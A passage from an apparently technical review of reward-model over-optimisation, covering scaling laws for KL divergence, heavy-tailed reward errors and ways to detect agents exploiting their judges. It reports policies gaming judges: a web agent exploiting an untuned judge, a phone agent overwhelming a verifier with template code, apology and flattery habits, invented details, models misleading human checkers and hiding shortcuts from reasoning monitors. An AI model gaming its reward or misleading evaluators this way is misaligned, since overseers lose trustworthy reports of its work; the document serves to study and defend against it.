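The gain peaks where its derivative, $\alpha - \beta - \beta \ln d$, is zero. This happens at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1} = e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$, where $d^2$ is about 20 nats. The gain falls back to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta} = e^{2.5} \approx 12.2$. Under this law, that distance is $e \approx 2.7$ times the distance of the peak, whatever the coefficients.

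The curve is flat near its peak, so stopping somewhat early gives up little of the gain. At 9 nats, less than half the divergence at the peak, the policy already has 94% of the maximum gain. Stopping late is more dangerous because the losses can grow without limit. A developer who is unsure where the peak is should therefore err towards stopping early.

Some later papers wrongly give the best-of-n law for both methods. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), for example, gives the reinforcement-learning law as a term in $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ minus a term in $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ and credits it to Gao and colleagues. With the same coefficients as above, that formula puts the peak at 1.6 nats instead of 20. Stopping there would give up more than a third of the gain that the correct law predicts.

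The logarithmic form is less certain than its wide use suggests. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. It fitted well, but a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n law, had a similar error. The two shapes can be hard to tell apart within the range researchers usually measure, but they differ much more when extrapolated.

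### Distance, penalties and policy size

Reinforcement learning and best-of-n optimise by different amounts at the same KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more divergence to reach the same reward, and also more before it over-optimised. Some of a policy's drift changes its wording or habits without affecting the proxy or gold reward. When they compared the methods at equal proxy reward, the gold rewards were much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. A divergence that is safe for one method therefore can't serve as a limit for the other.

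Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not improve the trade-off between divergence and gold reward. It stopped the policy earlier along the same curve, much as ending the run early would have. The team warned that this result could be sensitive to their settings. They also compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started better and gained less, but the divergence at which gold reward peaked and the gap between proxy and gold reward were almost the same for both.

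The law also predicts that retraining the reward model $k$ times at equal distances during a run raises the final gold reward by $\beta d \ln k$, if the coefficients stay the same and distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they expected the law to break down when the rounds become very short.

A gold model is also an imperfect stand-in for people. The proxies had the same architecture as the gold model and learned from its noiseless labels. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from its labeller, but it does not measure how well the labeller's judgements match what people want. If human labellers prefer answers that only look correct, a policy could reach a high gold reward and still be over-optimised.

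### Why the gain starts with a square root

Both laws express the gain in terms of the square root of the divergence. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, show why this is the natural scale near the start. They use the reweighted policy that solves the KL-regularised objective, writing $t$ for $1/\beta$ and $r$ for the proxy score. For small $t$, average quality rises in proportion to $t$, but the divergence rises in proportion to $t^2$. The gain is therefore proportional to the square root of the divergence:

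$$\text{gain} \approx A\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}} + B\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}, \qquad A = \sqrt{2}\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(J,r)}{\sigma_r},$$

where $J$ is quality as people rate it and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the proxy scores. The coefficient $A$ measures how closely the proxy follows quality overall. A perfect proxy gives $A = \sqrt{2}\,\sigma_J$, where $\sigma_J$ is the standard deviation of quality. A proxy whose independent error varies as much as quality does gives 71% of that.

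The coefficient $B$ depends on the quality of outputs with unusually high or low scores. An overall correlation does not measure this, so two reward models can have the same correlation with human ratings while one levels off much sooner. Choi and colleagues estimated both coefficients from human ratings of 30% of the items in datasets of summaries, translations and stories, then predicted the gains on the rest. Their predictions were more accurate with both coefficients than with $A$ alone.

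The team checked the method only up to 0.1 nats of divergence, so it is known to work only for gentle optimisation. A negative $B$ shows that the gain is starting to level off, but it does not show that the gain will later collapse. When the team trained a model with DPO and scored it with a separate reward model, the gain was about half that of the idealised reweighting at the same divergence.

### Current models and a KL penalty

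Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, ran a gold-model experiment with newer models and added a KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues had mostly left out. They trained small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 policies against proxy reward models built on the same two base models. As the gold reward, their stand-in for true reward, they used the average score of two 8-billion-parameter reward models. After 600 steps, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward.

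The gold reward levelled off but did not collapse. In one run, it peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, while the unsupported share of the proxy gain grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at the end. The size of the decline seemed to depend on the penalty. With a coefficient of 0.001, the gold reward fell 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 at coefficients of 0.01 and 0.05. These comparisons rest on single runs, but they fit Gao and colleagues' view that a penalty stops the policy partway along the curve. A plateau is less alarming than a collapse but easier for a developer to miss, because the training reward keeps rising and spot checks show no decline in quality.

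The experiment also shows that a reward model's accuracy is a poor predictor of what a policy will learn to exploit. The Qwen-based and Llama-based proxies were both 79.8% accurate on held-out comparisons. Policies trained on the Qwen-based proxy invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in response to 97–100% of test questions, up from 83–95% before reinforcement learning. Policies trained on the Llama-based proxy instead left 67–98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10–21%, and typically explained how to look the answer up.

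Neither proxy distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones in these tests, but one gave higher scores to confident detail and the other to displays of diligence. Both proxies also failed to penalise answers that adopted a user's wrong suggestion, but they didn't score those answers higher either, and the habit did not become more common. A reward model's failure to penalise a bad behaviour is therefore most harmful when the model also gives that behaviour higher scores.

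### How much more comparisons can buy

A reward model trained on more comparisons should withstand more optimisation. Gao and colleagues confirmed this but found no simple law relating the two. Their reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derived such a law in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) and tested it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The team paired the answers, had the gold model label the pairs, and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on sets of 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. For 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-$N$ sampling reached at any $N$.

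With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, they find that the attainable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}.$$

The proof models training as a choice among a large set of possible answers. Each answer's gold reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each answer is usable for a given prompt with probability $p$. The starting policy's choice does not depend on reward. The gain $\Delta$ over that policy has two separate upper limits, one from the KL budget and one from the data.

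The limit from the KL budget uses a standard inequality for any quantity $f$ and any two distributions $P$ and $Q$:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[f] \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) + \ln \mathbb{E}_Q[e^f].$$

Let $P$ be the trained policy, $Q$ the starting policy, and $f$ the chosen answer's gain multiplied by some positive number $t$. Under the starting policy the gain is normally distributed around zero, so the last term is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives

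$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

This holds for every $t$, and the right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Choi and colleagues' perfect proxy has exactly this gain near the start.

The limit from the data comes from counting. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are usable for a given prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those brings an expected gain of zero. Even a policy that made perfect use of the data could do no better than pick the best of about $2pM$ answers. The expected maximum of that many normal draws is the $\kappa_N$ of the winner's curse, with its bound of $\sqrt{2\ln N}$. Putting the two limits together gives

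$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of this limit when the budget and the dataset are large. The policy compares every pair in a set of about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, which takes at most $M$ comparisons and ranks the whole set. It then chooses the highest-ranked usable answers. The same holds with noisy labels, although averaging out the noise takes more comparisons.

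### Setting the KL budget

The KL budget should therefore grow with $\ln(pM)$. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one lets the policy move further than the data supports. For best-of-N sampling, whose divergence is about $\ln N - 1$, this means increasing the number of candidates in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

The returns on labelling are small. Going from 10,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons raises $\ln M$ from 9.2 to 13.8. The budget can grow by 4.6 nats, and the attainable gain rises by a factor of

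$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 1{,}000{,}000}{\ln 10{,}000}} = \sqrt{1.5} \approx 1.22.$$

A hundred times as much labelling therefore increases the gain by about 22%. This figure ignores $p$. If each comparison is relevant to only 1% of prompts, the same increase in labelling raises the bound by about 37%, because the smaller dataset contains so few comparisons relevant to any one prompt.

For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, and did slightly better than $\sqrt{\ln M}$ when the team added realistic noise that changed a third of the labels. The two forms are almost linearly related over this range, so they could not be distinguished using small proxies. $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fit the larger proxies better. Returns diminish quickly under both forms. If the gain were proportional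 to $\ln M$ instead, a hundredfold increase in comparisons would add 50%.

The theorem explains why the gain stops rising, but not why it falls. Its upper limit holds for any proxy, but the second half of the proof uses a specific one, the expected gold reward given all the comparisons. Optimising that proxy further never lowers the policy's expected gold reward. Optimising a real reward model can, because the model may give an extreme score to an unfamiliar output, where the ideal score would move back towards the average.

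The advice about budgets may not carry over directly to reinforcement learning, because Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-N sampling and a reweighting of saved answers but did not train a policy. Reinforcement learning uses more divergence for the same improvement, so a budget of exactly $\ln M$ nats could stop it too early. The value of $p$ is also unknown in practice, so the law is more useful for adjusting a working budget after collecting more labels than for setting one from scratch.

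### When a KL penalty gives no protection

All these laws assume that a policy has to move further from its starting point to collect a larger proxy reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this assumption can fail completely. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.) It fails when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but not rare enough. Formally, a distribution is heavy-tailed if

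$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{sx}\,\Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } s > 0,$$

so its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Incomes and financial returns are common examples, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

Their theorem states that if scores under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit. To construct one, raise the probability of outputs that score above some high threshold $x$ to $c/x$ and leave the relative probabilities of everything else unchanged. These outputs score at least $x$ and now appear in a share $c/x$ of attempts, so together they add about $c$ or more to the average. The divergence is roughly

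$$\frac{c}{x}\,\ln\frac{c/x}{\Pr(X > x)}.$$

If the tail is heavy, the share $c/x$ shrinks faster than the logarithm rises as $x$ grows. The table compares a heavy tail of $1/x^3$ with a light tail of $e^{-x}$, using $c = 5$. In each row, the average score rises by about 5 or more.

| Threshold $x$ | Share of attempts above it | Divergence, heavy tail (nats) | Divergence, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
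| 100 | 5% | 0.49 | 4.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.0095 | 5.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005% | 0.00014 | 5.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy in the last row behaves exactly like the reference in all but five of every million attempts, so its true reward is almost unchanged (unless true reward also has a heavy tail). Yet its proxy reward has risen by several points, and its divergence from the reference is so small that no practical penalty on divergence would prevent this. With the light tail, the same gain in proxy reward always requires a divergence of about 5 nats.

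With normal errors, a fixed share of the winner's lead is real, but this result also does not hold when the errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are independent of true reward and have a sufficiently heavier tail than it does, selecting for ever higher scores eventually gives no gain in true reward. The top scores then consist almost entirely of error, even though every output is still within the training distribution.

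If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward, loosening the KL penalty keeps raising true reward. The learned reward $r$ is the sum of true reward $V$ and error $X$, so the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ in the optimal policy splits into $e^{V/\beta}$ and $e^{X/\beta}$. Because $V$ and $X$ are independent, the second factor does not change how much the first shifts the policy toward higher true reward.

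Independence is a strong requirement, however. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, true quality is normally distributed. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but its standard deviation is 2 for outputs within one standard deviation of average quality and zero for all others. Scores above 6 then come from mediocre outputs with large errors more than a million times as often as from excellent ones. No matter how strict the selection is, the average quality of the selected outputs stays less than one standard deviation above the overall average. Kwa and colleagues suggest that some kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw a decline.

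They also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked roughly normal on text written by a chat model, though one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that the larger reward model scored unusually high. A policy that wrote the best of these in 1% of its answers would have raised its average score by about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13 nats from the starting model. This is weak evidence that the errors are light-tailed, since the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs and both reward models are now old.

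The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find one. A bounded reward rules them out. With a pass-or-fail judge like Yang and colleagues', no rare attempt can outweigh a million ordinary ones. GRPO limits its updates in a similar way, because dividing by the group's standard deviation caps the advantage of any single attempt. The result matters more for unbounded rewards, such as a trading agent's profit or a program's measured speed-up. Clipping those rewards restores the protection but removes the incentive to pursue real gains or avoid real losses beyond the limit.

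### What single responses leave unknown about agents

The experiments behind these laws optimised a single response to each prompt. Gao and colleagues mention visually similar results in the WebGPT environment but give no details. Yang and colleagues' run with three training passes per batch also looked similar, but one curve can't establish a law for agents. Stale data could also explain the decline in that run.

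It is not even clear how to measure an agent's distance from the reference policy. A total divergence of 12 nats averages 0.04 nats per token over a 300-token answer, but only 0.004 over a 3,000-token trajectory. All 12 nats could also come from a single decision, which is enough to make certain an action that the reference policy took once in 160,000 attempts. An agent that changes its wording slightly everywhere can thus have the same total divergence as one that always presses one wrong button, and nobody has shown which of the two should count as further from the reference policy in a scaling law for agents.

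The laws also describe continuous scores, whereas a judge of trajectories often returns only yes or no. The proxy reward then has a maximum, and over-optimisation means replacing real successes with failures that the judge accepts. Hu and Chong's trained judge rejects some real successes, so a policy that always succeeded would get an average reward of about 0.85, while a policy that always produced one kind of failure the judge always accepts would get 1. Whether true success declines gradually or drops suddenly once the policy finds such a failure probably depends on how often the warmed-up policy already produces it.

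Each label may also be less informative for agents. A label on one shopping trajectory could reveal little about tasks on other websites, which would correspond to a small $p$ in Aouad and colleagues' model. Answers in that model are also independent of each other, while an agent's attempts share pages, tools and early mistakes. The proof by Kwa and colleagues for language models assumes that the policy fully determines what happens next. This holds when the policy only adds tokens to a text, but it can fail on a live shopping site, where an item can sell out between two clicks.

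Agents also have ways to raise their scores that a model writing a single answer lacks. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists tools, tests, logs and observation channels among the things an agent can exploit. For example, a coding agent that rewrites a failing test changes the evidence the reward model receives. Gao and colleagues excluded such deliberate manipulation from their laws because their models were too weak for it, and warned that the laws might no longer hold once models were capable of it.

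## How agents exploit a reward model and how to notice

Reward rises both when a policy is learning the task and when it is exploiting the reward model, so developers can't tell the two apart from the training curve. They need another check, such as a second judge or a person who reads the attempts. The published cases differ in what the policy learned and in how much anyone measured.

### One web agent and three judges

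Yang and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter web agent with three judges. One was GPT-4.1, and another was Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model that reads images and text, used without further training. The third was a judge the same size as Qwen3-VL-8B that they trained to reproduce GPT-4.1's verdicts.

With the untuned judge, training reward climbed higher, but success on Online-Mind2Web was much lower. The team could see this because GPT-4.1, rather than the untuned judge, graded the evaluation attempts. They describe the run as clear reward hacking but do not report what the agent had learned to do. It may have found a single trick or drifted into many kinds of half-finished work.

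A failed attempt can look convincing. In one published example, the agent was asked to find the closest five-star dentist to the zip code 98011. It searched a health directory, filtered for five stars and named a dentist listed as 0.2 miles away. The name and rating were correct, but the directory was still searching around Quincy, a town with a different zip code, and measured the distance from there. The trained judge rejected the attempt because the screenshots showed the wrong location. A judge that relied on the agent's answer would probably have accepted it.

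Each of the 12,500 attempts in that judge's training data came with GPT-4.1's verdict and its reasons. The team then tested the judge on 500 other attempts from different stages of training. It agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8% of them and had an F1 score of 92.1%. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of accepted attempts that succeeded, and recall, the share of successes that the judge accepted.)

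These two figures imply that the trained judge accepted at most about 25% of the attempts GPT-4.1 rejected. The two models disagreed on 51 attempts, and the F1 score implies that both accepted about 297 and both rejected about 152. The 25% assumes that the trained judge accepted all 51 disputed attempts. If each model accepted half of them, the share falls to 14%.

| Success rate (%) by training judge | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Average |
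|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74.1 | 67.0 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| Trained 8-billion-parameter judge | 68.9 | 67.3 | 68.7 | 68.3 |

The averages are almost equal partly because a lead on DeepShop offsets a deficit on WebVoyager. The lead is seven tasks out of 150, which could easily be chance. The deficit is about 31 tasks out of 595, or roughly two standard errors, so the cheaper judge may have made the agent worse on WebVoyager. With one run per judge, ordinary variation between runs could also explain the deficit.

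Both judges had 8 billion parameters, so size can't explain why one failed and the other held up. The one that held up had trained on attempts from the same kind of agent in the same browser set-up. As in SWE-RM's collapsed run, the result depended on how well the reward model judged the attempts it had to score.

GPT-4.1 also supplied the labels for the 500-attempt test, so that test can't reveal errors that both judges make. The trained judge was also tested on AgentRewardBench, a set of 1,302 web-agent trajectories labelled by human experts. Its precision there was 72.8%, so more than a quarter of the attempts it accepted were failures. Yang and colleagues consider this a lower bound, because the trajectories came from other agents and lacked the browser messages the judge had learned to read. They also say the judge had the best F1 score on this benchmark, but their table lists a slightly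 higher score for GPT-4o (73.7 against 72.7).

### Code in place of an answer

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit in more detail. Gaia2 tests agents on a simulated phone with twelve apps, including email, a calendar and a shop. Its verifier compares every action that changes something, such as sending a message, with a list of correct actions written by human annotators. A program checks details that must match exactly, such as which email the agent replied to, and a language-model judge compares free text, such as the body of a message.

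When the team used an early version of this verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning, the agent learned to exploit it on search tasks. These tasks require only one such action, a message to the user with the answer, so the outcome depended almost entirely on the judge.

The agent began to fill its messages with increasingly complex strings of code. In the published example, it had to find the contact who shared the most calendar events with the user. Its message opened like an ordinary answer but had a long series of nested template commands for counting events in place of the name. The judge accepted it. Froger and colleagues report that the code overwhelmed the judge. They added a second check, on the style of the message, to every task and report that it prevented further exploitation.

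They also tested the verifier on 450 trajectories that people had labelled.

| | Agreement with people | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaia2's verifier | 98% | 99% | 95% |
| A single prompted judge | 72% | 53% | 83% |

Both rows use the same language model, so the gap comes from dividing the work into exact checks and narrow questions. Almost half of the attempts the single judge accepted had failed.

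A precision of 99% is still not evidence that the verifier will remain accurate when an agent trains against it, because the 450 trajectories came from running models on the benchmark that had never trained against it. The team also altered correct action sequences in known ways to see whether the verdict changed, but they note that such tests catch only problems that someone anticipated. Developers can make the tests harder over time by adding every exploit they find.

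### Apologies and flattery

In the next two cases, the policies were chat models that learned habits people often like. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that had come to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy learned to apologise persistently, and its training collapsed. This evidence is thin, since the paper presents the case in a single figure without measurements.

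A modest preference for apologetic answers could still make the habit spread. Suppose people preferred the apologetic answer in 60% of otherwise equal pairs. A Bradley–Terry reward model would then add $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ to the score of any answer with an apology. If the starting policy apologises in 5% of its answers and the KL coefficient is 0.1, the optimal policy under the KL-regularised objective would multiply the odds of an apology by $(0.6/0.4)^{1/0.1} \approx 58$ and apologise in about 75% of its answers. An apology fits almost any question and takes only a few words, so the policy can raise its reward this way without answering better.

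A related problem appeared in ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, one that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained why in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (both 2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

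OpenAI's offline evaluations and a trial with a small share of users had both looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it shared a weakness with the new reward. If people tend to like agreement, they will give agreeable answers a thumbs-up and also favour the more agreeable model in a trial.

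### An imperfect reward model that did little harm

UI-TARS-2, a computer-use agent from ByteDance, is the main counterexample. Part of its reinforcement learning used general tasks without reference answers on 690 websites. Its developers trained UI-TARS-2 itself as the reward model, which scored each attempt from its full text and last five screenshots. Training reward rose steadily, and the developers found no substantial signs of exploitation when they inspected the rewards by hand.

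They also tested the reward model on 300 attempts that people had labelled. It had an F1 score of 83.8 and accepted failures fairly often, though the developers do not give the rate. The rate can't be worked out from the F1 score alone. If half of the 300 attempts were successes, a model with this score could accept 80% of successes and 11% of failures, or 95% of successes and 32% of failures. Accepting every attempt would then give an F1 score of 67.

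Results on other benchmarks are better evidence that the agent really improved. UI-TARS-2's success rate rose from 43.0% to 47.5% on OSWorld, which covers desktop tasks, and from 64.6% to 73.3% on AndroidWorld, which covers phone tasks. Programs check the outcome on both, so the agent could not have gained by persuading a judge. But it also trained on games and on questions with known answers, so the gains can't be attributed to the learned reward alone.

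The developers argue that when the reward model wrongly accepts a failed attempt, training still benefits overall, because the attempt contains many correct steps and rewarding those helps more than rewarding the wrong ones hurts.

This argument fails in a simple case. Suppose that every attempt at the boots request reaches the right product page. Half then check that size 42 is in stock and succeed, while the other half skip the check and fail. The judge accepts 90% of the real successes. The table shows the expected reward for each choice, minus the average.

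| Share of failures the judge accepts | Average reward | Checking the size | Skipping the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.60 | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.95 | −0.05 | +0.05 |

The steps that lead to the product page occur equally often in attempts that check the size and attempts that don't, so their gains and losses cancel, however many steps there are. The policy learns to check the size only if the judge accepts unchecked attempts less often than real successes.

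The explanation works better early in training, when many attempts never reach the right page. If the reward model wrongly accepts an attempt that does reach it, training makes a useful step more likely. This benefit shrinks as the agent masters the earlier steps, which suggests that false positives do more harm later in a run.

UI-TARS-2's reward model may have accepted each common kind of failure less often than it accepted real successes, or training may have ended before the policy found a failure that the reward model reliably accepted. The developers' experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. The developers also suggest that judges work well for agents because task completion is more concrete than text quality. Concreteness can't be enough on its own, since the agent in Yang and colleagues' project exploited an untuned judge on similar web tasks.

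### A second judge on held-out tasks

The most direct way to notice exploitation during a run is to measure success on held-out tasks with something other than the training judge. A rule-based check is best where possible, and other tasks need a second judge. To make a rule-based check possible, a team that trains on live shopping sites can add a small self-hosted shop with fixed stock and prices, and have a program inspect the basket.

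The second judge should have different weaknesses from the first. In Yang and colleagues' main run, GPT-4.1 supplied the reward and graded the evaluation curves. GPT-4o and o4-mini graded the final benchmark results, which makes those results more trustworthy, but all three models come from OpenAI and could share some weaknesses. A judge from another developer would be a stronger check.

Both judges should score the same held-out attempts. Comparing training reward with held-out success is less informative, because the two sets of tasks may differ in difficulty. Suppose that early in the run the training judge accepts 62% of held-out attempts and the second judge accepts 58%. If the figures are later 75% and 57%, the gap has grown from four points to 18, and the agent has probably learned something that only the training judge rewards.

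An imperfect second judge can still reveal a decline in true success. Suppose it wrongly accepts 10% of failures and wrongly rejects 10% of successes. If true success falls from 60% to 40%, the measured rate falls from 58% to 42%, which is a smaller drop but still easy to see. This reasoning fails if the policy's new behaviour also raises the second judge's error rate.

Small changes in success rate need more careful interpretation. With 300 held-out tasks and a success rate of 60%, the difference between two independent evaluations has a standard error of four percentage points. A single drop of that size could be chance, but a steady decline over several evaluations is much less likely to be. Using the same tasks in every evaluation reduces the noise.

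Judging is cheap compared with the rest of the run. Yang and colleagues paid about $545 for 43,200 GPT-4.1 verdicts, or 1.3 cents each. At that price, a second opinion on 300 attempts costs under four dollars, and one every ten iterations of a 140-iteration run would cost about $53 in total. (Running the browsers for those attempts is extra.)

### Reading the attempts that passed

Different judges can make the same errors, so people also need to read some of the attempts, especially those that passed. Yang and colleagues inspected 100 attempts marked as failures and traced 51 to blocked pages and other problems with the websites, 27 to poor reasoning or missing knowledge, and 13 to misread pages or misplaced clicks. The other nine came from unclear tasks or, in a few cases, from a judge that had rejected a success. Reading attempts marked as failures shows what to improve, but it can't reveal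 failures that the judge accepted.

To estimate the share of false passes, a team can draw 100 accepted attempts at random early in the run and another 100 later. Say that people find 10 false passes in the first set and 25 in the second. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{100} + \frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{100}} \approx 0.053,$$

so the rise of 0.15 is about 2.8 standard errors. A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred such comparisons. Smaller audits or smaller changes give weaker evidence.

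| Attempts read each time | Rise from 10% to 25% | Rise from 10% to 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.4 standard errors | 0.5 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 400 | 5.7 | 2.1 |

A rise from 10% to 25% in the share of accepted attempts that actually failed can cancel out an apparent gain in training reward. If the judge accepted 60% of attempts at the first audit and 70% at the second, training reward rose by ten points, but real successes that the judge accepted fell from 54% to 52.5% of all attempts.

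Even a constant share of false passes among accepted attempts can be a warning sign. The share should fall as the agent improves, because there are fewer failures for the judge to accept by mistake. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of successes and 20% of failures. False passes make up 34% of accepted attempts when the agent succeeds 30% of the time, and should make up 18% when it succeeds 50% of the time. If the share is still 34% at that point, the judge must now be accepting about 47% of failures, which suggests that the agent's failures have become more convincing.

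Random sampling is a good way to estimate how often an exploit occurs but a slow way to find a new one. If an exploit appears in 2% of accepted attempts, a random sample of 100 will include about two cases on average and has a 13% chance of including none. If the reward model gives graded scores and the exploit always lands in the top tenth, 100 attempts from that tenth will include about 20. It is therefore worth reading the highest-scoring attempts separately, but their results should stay out of the estimated rate. A pass-or-fail judge doesn't rank attempts, so the best substitute is to read those that it accepted and the second judge rejected.

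Training can also make failures harder for people to recognise. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues had people with limited time check answers about long passages and solutions to programming problems. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong outputs rose by 24% on the passages and 18% on the programs. The favourable user trial of GPT-4o in 2025 also suggests that approval can be misleading.

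Human audits can therefore understate how fast exploitation is growing. If auditors miss a fifth of false passes early on and half of them later, measured rates of 10% and 25% correspond to true rates of 12.5% and 50%. A team can estimate how many failures auditors miss by adding some known failures to each batch. As the dentist example shows, auditors should see the screenshots as well as the final answer. They should not know which stage of training an attempt came from.

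### Length, wording, drift and disagreement

Several signals that are easier to measure can suggest where to look for exploitation, although none can establish it alone. Length is the simplest, but whether it rises or falls means little. The agent in Yang and colleagues' main run improved while its average attempt shrank from 14.0 steps to 8.9 and from 10,900 tokens to 7,900, although it wrote more at each step. UI-TARS-2 also improved during its training on graphical interfaces, while its reasoning at each step became shorter.

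Tracking which kinds of text are growing is more informative than tracking total length alone. Yang and colleagues searched the agent's reasoning for phrases typical of four habits, such as summarising earlier attempts or diagnosing a blocked page. Steps that diagnosed a blocked page rose from 14.2% of all steps to 23.7%, and their average length grew from 273 tokens to 440. Steps with none of the four habits grew less, from an average of 282 tokens to 325. The same search method could count apologies, or code in messages that should contain a name.

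The agent increasingly argued that its answer met each condition of the request, which is harder to interpret than the other three habits. It could reflect more careful checking or a style that persuades the judge. A developer can test this by deleting those arguments from the records of attempts and running the judge again. If many verdicts change while the screenshots stay the same, the judge is relying too heavily on the agent's own account.

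A shortcut may also appear openly in the agent's written reasoning, but developers should be wary of penalising it there. Google reported in October 2026 that accidentally penalising shortcuts in a model's written reasoning made openly discussed shortcuts rarer but unmentioned ones more common.

KL divergence from the warmed-up model is worth logging even when the objective has no KL penalty. Given the fitted laws for over-optimisation, large drift is a reason to inspect the policy more closely, but it doesn't prove harm. In the chat experiments of Huang and colleagues, the policies that drifted further also won more comparisons on an outside benchmark. The average divergence can hide a change in one decision, so a developer should also list the tokens whose probability has grown most. This list would show template commands in a message to a user long before they dominated the average.

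Disagreement between reward models can also signal exploitation. Wang and colleagues' two proxy reward models gave high scores to different bad habits, so scoring each policy's outputs with both might have exposed either habit. Comparing the scores would not have revealed a shared weakness, such as not penalising answers that adopted a user's wrong suggestion.

For pass-or-fail judges, the signal is the share of attempts on which two judges disagree. If they disagree on 10% of attempts at the start, a batch of 240 attempts should contain about 24 disagreements, with a standard error of about five. Forty disagreements in one batch would be more than three standard errors above that and a good reason to read them. A judge trained on another judge's verdicts is a poor check on that judge because it has learned many of the same mistakes.

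The policy's internal activations may eventually provide another signal of exploitation. Huang and colleagues sorted a chat model's responses to 100 prompts by hand into exploiting and normal ones, then compared the vectors in the model's last layer. The average similarity was 0.67 among exploiting responses and 0.75 among normal ones, but only 0.45 between the two groups. Some of the difference may reflect shared wording, and the paper doesn't report how often an alarm based on these vectors would be wrong. Because people had to identify the exploiting responses first, the vectors are for now better suited to finding more examples of a known exploit than to discovering a new one.

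## Measures against over-optimisation and what they achieve

The right remedy for over-optimisation depends on why the reward model failed. If the policy has drifted towards outputs that the reward model was not trained to score, a developer can limit the drift or update the reward model. Neither helps much if the judge isn't given the decisive evidence, such as the contents of the shopping basket. Most tests of these measures used chat or summarisation, with a large "gold" reward model or a prompted judge in place of people, and only the work on better judges tested agents.

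### A KL penalty

A KL penalty takes little compute, since it only requires the reference policy's probabilities for text the policy has already written. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on chat prompts with PPO. When they raised the penalty's coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1, the proxy reward fell, but the policy's win rate against the warmed-up model, as scored by a judge, rose. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a penalty mostly stops the policy earlier along the same curve. If a weak penalty lets the policy pass the peak, a stronger one gives a better final model even though the reward model is no more accurate.

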